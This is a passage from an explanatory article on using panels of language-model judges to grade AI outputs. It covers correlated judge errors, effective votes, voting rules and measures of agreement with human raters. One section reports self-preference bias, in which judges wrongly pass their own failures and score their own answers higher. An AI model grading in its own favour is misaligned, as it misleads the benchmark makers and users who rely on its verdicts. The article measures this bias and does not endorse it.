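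Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on juries made by asking one judge several times which of two responses was better, with settings that added some randomness to its answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the formula for independent votes typically missed the jury's real accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the beta-binomial formula by 0.8. On PandaLM, a broader set, the errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points.

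The correlations on LLMBar were high, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was right less than half the time, extra votes should if anything have lowered its accuracy, so the small rise is probably noise.

High correlations are unsurprising when all the votes come from one model. Juries of different models also did worse than the formula for independent votes predicted, but the beta-binomial test covered only single-model juries.

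### The original case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, published in 2024 by researchers at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case for panels. It tested whether three small models (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) could replace GPT-4, then the usual judge. The test used five sets of factual questions, three answerable with one search and two that needed several, plus Chatbot Arena Hard. The panel graded answers to the factual questions as pass or fail by majority vote. For Chatbot Arena Hard, it averaged scores from 1 to 5, because the three judges often gave three different scores.

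The first three columns below show each judge's chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) with Cohere's human annotators. The last shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each judge's ranking of the tested models and the public Chatbot Arena ranking, which comes from users' votes.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
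| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost less than a seventh as much. On the HotpotQA questions that needed several searches, the difference between the panel's scores and the human scores also varied less across tested models. The standard deviation of that difference was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

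But GPT-4 was a weak baseline. It was the worst single judge in three of the four columns, even though the factual tasks only required checking whether an answer contained the reference answer. The researchers suspected that it was reasoning too much and bringing in outside knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap.

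The panel scored 0.014 higher than Haiku alone on Natural Questions and 0.012 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. It had a sizeable advantage over every individual judge only on Chatbot Arena, where it averaged scores instead of taking a majority vote. The study therefore showed that three cheap models could replace one expensive model that was grading badly, but it gave much weaker evidence that voting itself improves accuracy.

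### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI
- Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic
- Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google
- Qwen3-32B from Alibaba
- Mistral Large 3 from Mistral
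- DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek

The three main tests used ChaosNLI, a collection of language questions, each answered by 100 people. In its MNLI and SNLI parts, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the AlphaNLI part, the judge chooses between two possible explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each part and treated the most common human answer as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with one in each pair known to be better.

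Kohli defines the number of effective votes by the formula that RoPoLL uses for averaged scores:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average error correlation over all pairs of judges. A pair's error correlation is the correlation between two lists, one per judge, with a 1 for each item the judge got wrong and a 0 for each it got right. On MNLI, φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

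To estimate how much correlated errors reduced the accuracy of the majority vote, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently. The simulation handled items with low, medium and high human disagreement separately, so that errors the judges shared because an item was hard would not be attributed to some other kind of dependence.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
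|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Nine independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the ideal for independent judges on the three language tasks, and 7 points below it on RewardBench. The best single judge effectively tied with the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tests.

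All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges labeled a pair of sentences a contradiction when people had not. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

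Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

There are three reasons not to read these results as a simple defeat for panels.

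First, Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the correct answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Someone who had chosen Claude because of its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, while the panel got 72.0%. The average judge got 67.5% on MNLI, so voting gained an average of 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

Second, many ChaosNLI items have no clear answer. If 45 people out of 100 choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that agree on the second label all count as wrong, though their answer may be reasonable. This probably makes the models' errors look more correlated than they would on questions with a good reference answer. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was worth only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

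Third, nine judges should not be expected to provide nine effective votes, because the formula lowers the count when some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that even ten human labels per item, drawn independently from the human answers, would amount to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which is still about twice the models' figure.

### Larger panels and newer judges

Adding more judges barely changes the result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. By Kohli's formula, the 32 models were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were. The panels had different members and the studies may have sampled different items, so small differences between the two studies' results mean little.

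Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% another, a good panel's votes should divide in roughly those proportions. They compared the panel's error with that of a small random sample of people. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. If additional models resembled the existing ones, doubling the panel to 64 would raise these figures by at most about 0.1.

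By a third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors were, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. This doesn't measure accuracy, because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still produce a poor average. The answer to the title's question therefore depends on what the panel is for, and is about two people for majority verdicts.

The choice of judges seems to matter more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and tried replacing one or two with any of the others. In every test, they found a panel that was more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The new models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and replaced strong models whose errors overlapped. But the team searched thousands of panels and compared them on the same items, so some of the small gain may be luck.

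Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Individually they were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right 98% of the time. The average error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the majority vote was less accurate than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

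The judges' errors may overlap partly because the judges are accurate. Once they handle all the straightforward cases, the remaining errors come mostly from ambiguous questions, wrong labels and questions that mislead every model. However, adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation on RewardBench. The study measured difficulty by how well older, weaker models did, which may not capture what is difficult for a strong model, and its experiment doesn't identify the cause of the overlap.

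Weaker judges' mistakes were more independent. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel from 1.9 to 3.8 effective votes on RewardBench, and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from going from an even number of judges to an odd one, because the study counted ties as errors. The three strongest judges alone were more accurate, at 93.3%, with only 1.4 effective votes, so choosing the panel with the most effective votes would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

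Effective votes are more useful for deciding how much to trust a result. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes but far fewer independent observations. On one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses. They found a significant preference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. Error bars on a benchmark score should therefore depend on the number of answers, not the number of votes.

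Judges on a panel can also make the same mistake about what people prefer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected human opinions on where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. Some of the advertisements were labelled "Sponsored". Eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted whether a person had preferred one version, the other or neither.

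| | Labelled advertisements | Unlabelled advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Small model trained on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote was again better than the average judge and about as good as the best one. Nearly all the judges rated the end of the reply as the best place for an advertisement, whether or not it was labelled. People preferred the end for labelled advertisements, but a late position within the reply for unlabelled ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human choices improved accuracy more than adding seven frontier judges. None of the accuracies is high, partly because people's preferences vary.

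### Can a better voting rule help?

A majority vote ignores how good each judge is. If the judges' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule gives each judge a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that judge's accuracy. In the earlier example with one judge at 90% and two at 70%, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges together have less weight than the strong one, so the weighted vote always follows the strong judge and is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the majority vote.

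Usually nobody knows how accurate each judge is. A standard method from 1979, Dawid–Skene, estimates this from the votes alone. It starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, often the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each judge is wrong. It then reweights the votes, updates the verdicts and repeats until they settle. In *Who can we trust?* (ICML 2026), Qian, Sun and colleagues take a similar approach to estimating the reliability of judges that compare pairs of answers. Their method consistently beat plain averaging on tests of text quality.

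These methods can go wrong when the judges' errors are correlated. If four judges share a bias and often agree, Dawid–Skene may overestimate their accuracy and give them even more weight.

Dependence-aware voting is designed to discount that kind of agreement. For example, a panel might have five judges that are each right 80% of the time. Three are near-copies that always vote alike, and the other two are independent. The copies win every majority vote, so the panel is right 80% of the time. Counting the copies as one judge would leave three independent votes, and their majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

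Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence one another. Let J_j be 1 if judge j passes an answer and 0 if it fails it. The rule passes the answer if

b₀ + Σ a_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k ≥ 0

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second covers every pair of judges and adds b_jk when both pass the answer. If two judges tend to pass the same bad answers, b_jk is negative, and their joint approval counts for less than two separate approvals. If the judges are equally linked on good and bad answers, the pair terms cancel, leaving only a weighted vote. The program fits all these values to the votes, without human labels, by alternating between estimating the correct verdicts and refitting the model.

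The tests used six judges on three pass/fail tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

| Voting rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted majority | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Dependence-aware, same links for good and bad answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Dependence-aware, different links | 90% | 79% | 68% |

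Like Kohli, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that weighting judges by accuracy does little. Kohli's main comparison covered Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting, which both assume that judges make errors independently. These rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if its judges' errors were independent. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests, the weighted vote that makes the same assumption gained only 1 to 3 points over a plain majority, so the gains of 8 to 10 points don't contradict Kohli's result.

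Studies differ on whether modelling the correlations between judges helps. Kohli tried a method that chose weights to minimise correlated error. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, about 1.4 points, but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues used correlations to choose which verdicts to keep, and found no improvement over a plain majority on any of eight fact-checking datasets. But their method never changes a verdict, so it does not directly test voting that accounts for correlations.

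Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective votes. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the number of effective votes depends only on the average correlation, and the pattern of agreement can contain more information. In an extreme case, each judge might pass half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, but the judges might all vote the same way on good answers and split on bad ones. A majority vote could not distinguish good answers from bad, while a rule based on how much the judges agreed could do so almost perfectly. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in cases like this, majority voting remains inferior however many judges there are.

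It is unclear how often real panels have patterns that a program can exploit. The method also needs a lot of data. Its best results came from fitting it to 1,000 to 3,000 items, more than many benchmarks contain. Most importantly, the main results don't include the accuracy of the best single judge. Raising a panel's accuracy from 80% to 90% is not a reason to use the panel if one of its members gets 91% alone. Until someone makes that comparison, it would be sensible to try dependence-aware voting only alongside a sample of human verdicts that can show whether it helps.

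### What a panel still offers

A panel still reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge. If a benchmark's makers have human verdicts on a reasonable number of answers, they can use them to pick a single judge that will probably be as accurate as a panel, for much less money. Without those verdicts, a majority vote gives them roughly the accuracy of a good panel member instead of one picked at random.

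The second benefit of a majority vote is that it dilutes self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas, so they could identify when a judge wrongly passed a reply. Even with such clear criteria, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models.

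On the instruction-following test IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges. It reduced self-preference bias but did not remove it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than the panel did, a gap that could easily change the ranking of leading models.

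How well a panel protects against bias depends on which models are on it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family in direct comparisons, so changing the panel's members can change which answers win. Panels also reduced other biases in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), where groups of three different models had 37% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment and 35% less when rating toxicity. A carefully chosen single judge might do as well.

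Finally, disagreement shows which verdicts need checking. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed, but on only 63.1% of the rest. If people had regraded every disputed item, they would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but they would have had to regrade 681 of the 1,000 items. Microsoft's three judges disagreed less often, on about 24% of claims. The other 29 mistakes by Kohli's panel were unanimous, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

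## How is a panel's agreement with human ratings measured?

Benchmark makers check a panel by having people grade a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of verdicts. They usually report the result as one number, such as a rank correlation of 0.9 or 85% agreement. The common measures capture different things, so a panel can do well on one and badly on another.

### Rank correlation

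Suppose people and a panel both grade 100 answers from each of five models. The scores are the percentages of answers that pass:

| Tested model | People | Panel | Panel plus 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 69 | 79 |
| B | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 48 | 58 |
| E | 38 | 35 | 45 |

The panel swaps the top two models and otherwise puts them in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation is based on d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

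r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A and B are each one rank off, so Σd² is 2. With n = 5 models, r_s is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of models instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ for the same rankings, so a τ of 0.8 doesn't mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.9.

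In the last column, the panel gives every model ten more points. The ranks are the same, so the correlations are still 0.9 and 0.8, even though the panel now gives model B 81% and people gave it 70%. Rank correlation cannot detect this difference in strictness. That doesn't matter if the benchmark only ranks models, but a high rank correlation can't support a claim that a model gets 81% of answers right. Pearson's correlation uses the scores instead of the ranks, but adding a constant doesn't change it either.

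*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI on occupational tasks, counted a response as acceptable if it scored 7 or more. The judges' raw scores misstated the acceptance rate by a median of 24 percentage points, and by 58 at worst. Shifting the scores to correct their average still left a median error of 11 points, because the acceptance rate depends on how many responses are close to the cutoff.

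Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Human raters scored A and B only 2 points apart, so swapping them is a minor mistake, but swapping D and E, which are 12 points apart, would give the same correlations. With so few models, a high correlation is also weak evidence, because one random ordering in 24 would have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.8 with the human ranking.

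### Ties

The scores of whole models rarely tie, but pass/fail verdicts on single answers tie constantly. Suppose people and a panel grade the same 100 answers:

| | Panel passes | Panel fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 45 | 15 |
| People fail | 5 | 35 |

For Spearman's correlation, tied answers each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. The shortcut formula above doesn't work when there are ties, so the program calculates Pearson's correlation on the ranks.

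For Kendall's, the standard solution is a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(pairs not tied by people × pairs not tied by the panel)

A pair of answers is in the same order if people and the panel pass the same answer and fail the other. There are 45 × 35 = 1,575 such pairs, and 15 × 5 = 75 in the opposite order. People give different verdicts to the two answers in 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, and the panel does so in 50 × 50 = 2,500, so τ_b is (1,575 − 75)/√(2,400 × 2,500), or 0.61. Spearman's correlation is also 0.61, because the two measures are always equal for pass/fail verdicts.

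The ordinary Kendall formula divides by all 4,950 pairs instead and gives 0.30. "Kendall's tau" can therefore mean two very different numbers for the same verdicts, so a benchmark's makers should say which formula they used.

### Single answers or whole models?

The figure of 0.61 measures agreement on single answers, while the 0.8 measures agreement on the order of the five models. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work checked judges mostly on single answers, without regard to which system wrote them. Such a check can miss a judge's bias for or against particular systems. Gera and colleagues instead had judges score many systems, ranked the systems by those scores and compared the result with a human ranking.

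Suppose the human scores for models A to E are correct. One judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, whichever model wrote the answer, so it agrees with people on 80% of answers. It gives the five models average scores of about 63, 62, 57, 50 and 43, which are closer together than the human scores but in the same order. A second, biased judge makes only 20 mistakes in 500 answers, so it agrees with people on 96% of them. But every mistake is to pass a bad answer by model C, which raises C's score from 61 to 81 and puts it in first place. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking falls to 0.6.

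Choosing between these judges by their agreement with human ratings on single answers would select the one that ranks the models worse. Its bias toward one model remains when scores are averaged over many answers, while the other judge's random errors mostly cancel out.

Real judges can also match human rankings better than they match individual human votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study with hypotheses registered in advance, five judges compared nine systems in about 4,000 head-to-head contests. The median agreement with human votes was 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noise in the votes probably explains some of the disagreement. The median Kendall correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking was higher, at 0.667, but still below the study's threshold of 0.8.

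Of the 36 pairs that nine systems make, the two best judges each put two in the wrong order, the majority vote of all five judges put four in the wrong order, and the worst judge put 15. This fits the earlier finding that a vote rarely beats the best judge, though a difference of two pairs could easily be chance. The cheap models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people more closely than two larger Anthropic models did, at both levels, so price is a poor guide to choosing a judge.

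For a leaderboard, agreement on the order of models matters most, but measuring it well takes human verdicts on many answers from many models, which few teams can afford. A cheaper check is to compare the panel's pass rate with the human pass rate separately for each tested model. The ranking stays the same if the panel is five points too strict with every model, but it can change if the panel is five points too strict with one model and five points too lenient with another.

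*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, compares its judge's ratings with those of four people on 168 images from eight versions of a system. The judge's ratings were slightly lower on average, by 0.067 points, and the difference did not vary significantly between versions. This is reassuring, but with 21 images per version, the check could only have detected a fairly large bias.

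### Correcting for chance

In the 100-answer example, people and the panel agree on 80 answers. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. People pass 60% of answers and the panel passes 50%, so if both handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%, of them. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which people and the panel agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. In the example, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

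The correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. If people pass 95% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a real panel with this weakness. Three language models checked the labels in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs, to find faulty pairs. The paper compared them with a panel of three people, using the majority opinion of other people as the standard. The models agreed with that majority on 94.9% of pairs and the three people on 91.9%, but the models found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the three people found 46%.

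*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa so far, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on that benchmark, at 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%. The average gap between the two measures was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench.

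Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (A wins, B wins or a tie), and they conclude that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. This is an arithmetic error, since (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) is 0.78.

Ties probably explain most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. Zheng and colleagues found nearly the same figure for GPT-4 on the same benchmark in 2023 when they counted ties. So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, roughly 20 come from ties and 17 from chance.

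Reporting kappa is still good advice, but the gap between raw agreement and kappa reflects ties as much as chance agreement. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, reports agreement with and without ties. Its judge matched 72.4% of human choices when people had a preference. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement fell to 51–53%, and kappa was 0.25–0.28.

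Kappa depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that gives the right verdict on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but 0.43 if 95% are. Kappas from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. It is more informative to report separately how often the panel fails answers that people pass and how often it passes answers that people fail.

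A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. In Norman and colleagues' data, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas were much closer together on MT-Bench (0.376 to 0.511) than on JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875). The judges ran with reasoning switched off or kept short where possible, so the figures may understate their ability.

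Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is right. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a repeat reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

### How much agreement is enough?

On a widely used scale from the 1970s, a kappa above 0.6 counts as "substantial" agreement and one above 0.8 as "almost perfect". These cutoffs are arbitrary, and on some tasks the agreement between people is well below them. A better standard for a panel's agreement with human raters is how closely the raters agree with one another on the same answers.

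*MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, compared its judge with eleven people who gave 869 pass/fail labels on individual criteria. The judge agreed with people 82.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). People agreed with each other 79.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56, which suggests the judge is about as good as one more person. The judge was slightly stricter, passing 60.2% of the criteria compared with 61.9% for people.

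People can disagree far more than that. When human raters scored how much chatbots' answers risked harming animals, their ratings correlated at only about 0.5. It is tempting to treat 0.5 as the upper limit for any judge, but the real limit is higher. If each person's rating is a shared opinion plus independent personal noise, and two people correlate at r, then:

- one person correlates with the shared opinion at √r
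- the average of k people correlates with it at √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If individual human raters correlate with each other at r = 0.5, a judge that reproduced their shared opinion perfectly would correlate at 0.71 with a single rater and 0.87 with the average of three.

The same calculation shows how comparing a judge with pooled human ratings can make the judge look better than it is. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, one person's ratings would correlate with the average of three others' at 0.71 × 0.87, or 0.61. A judge that also gets 0.61 against that average is as good as a person. But if a paper accurately reported the judge's 0.61 next to the 0.5 correlation between people, readers would conclude that the judge had done better than people.

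This happens with real data. In the study of AI-generated images, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each of the four people, and 0.73 against their majority. Kappa between two people averaged 0.53. The judge seems at least as good as an individual rater, but most of its apparent lead of 0.20 comes from pooling the people's ratings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the effect with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. Agreement between people and models rose by 0.08 on average when the human majority replaced individual human labels, and by 0.07 when the model majority replaced individual models.

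Pooling reduces the noise in ratings, so a panel's correlation with human ratings tends to be higher when the human ratings are pooled too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three judges to rate the stance of political text, and three people rated 200 of the same items. The panel's median correlated with the human median at 0.85, compared with 0.77 between two people and 0.79 between two judges. This is good agreement, but less impressive than the comparison with 0.77 makes it look. If all the ratings reflected the same opinion plus random noise, the two medians should have correlated at about 0.91, treating medians like averages. The shortfall suggests that the judges share some views that people don't, which is another case of the correlated errors that limit voting.

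He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three software-engineering benchmarks with a fairer comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They held out each human rater in turn, measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others, and used this as the baseline for the judge's agreement with the human median. The best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges.

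Human raters disagreed much more on some questions than on others. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 on whether a summary of code covered its content and 0.23 on whether code was readable. Six people rated each message describing a code change from 0 to 4, and their highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on almost half of the messages.

Looking only at these disputed items can also mislead. Judges sometimes seem to beat people on them, but He and colleagues show that the way the items are selected can produce this result even if the judge is no better at seeing past the confusion. The items are selected because these particular people disagreed about them, so those people's agreement is bound to be low, while the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. When the researchers replaced the judge with a person whose ratings had also been left out of the selection,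 that person seemed to have the same advantage on the disputed code summaries.

Measured agreement also depends on who the human raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a range of judges with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judges' average correlation with three experts ranged from 0.133 for the weakest judge to 0.550 for the strongest. With five crowdworkers, it was never above 0.053. The crowdworkers' ratings were probably mostly noise, in which case no judge could have agreed with them. A reported correlation with human ratings therefore means little unless the report says who the raters were.

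### The alternative annotator test

With the measures above, someone still has to decide whether a given figure is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge represents a group of people about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test can also be applied to a panel, using its majority verdict in place of a single judge's.

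1. At least three people grade the same sample of answers, ideally 50 to 100, and so does the judge.
2. Leave out one person, say Ana. For each answer, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as Ana, and the share who gave the same verdict as the judge.
3. Work out how often the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
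4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

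Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe grade 100 answers as pass or fail, and the judge and Ana are compared on how well they match Ben and Chloe. When Ben and Chloe disagree, Ana and the judge each match one of them, so they tie. When Ben and Chloe agree, Ana and the judge tie if they gave the same verdict. Otherwise, the one that matches Ben and Chloe does better. If the judge does better on 7 answers, Ana does better on 9, and they tie on 84, the judge's rate is 0.91 and Ana's is 0.93, because ties count for both.

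Let d be 1 for an answer on which Ana does better, −1 for one on which the judge does, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of d (here 0.02), s is its standard deviation (0.40) and n is the number of answers. If the three are experts, ε is 0.2 and t is about −4.5, so the judge wins easily. If they are crowdworkers, ε is 0.1 and t is about −2.0, with a p-value of about 0.025. That is low enough only if the judge also beats Ben and Chloe at about that level or better.

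The allowance let the judge in this example win despite doing slightly worse than Ana, and it is the weakest part of the method. With ε at 0.2 and 100 answers, a judge could do worse than Ana on 14 answers and better on only 2, and still pass if its results against Ben and Chloe were similar. It also seems odd to give judges the largest allowance when they replace experts, because mistakes often matter most on those tasks. Anyone who reports a pass should state the allowance.

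Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, almost all of them passed on four datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries. Adding four graded examples to the prompt brought two models above the threshold on SummEval. Combining models and prompts by majority vote did not reach the threshold. On average, the vote over all of them won against only 2% of the experts. Better prompting helped more than a panel here, though newer models may do better.

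Even a good judge is likely to fail the test if the human raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to show that anyone represents the group well. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the benchmark's makers can learn from it that their instructions are unclear or that the question has no agreed answer.

### How many answers should people grade?

A small sample gives a very rough kappa. If raw agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, as in the earlier example, the usual formula gives these 95% margins of error around a kappa of 0.60:

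| Answers graded by both people and the panel | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ± 0.35 |
| 50 | ± 0.22 |
| 100 | ± 0.16 |
| 200 | ± 0.11 |
| 500 | ± 0.07 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.05 |

With 50 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. That is enough to identify a useless judge but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one. With 869 labels, the formula gives about ± 0.05, close to the ± 0.06 that *MSI-Bench* reports.

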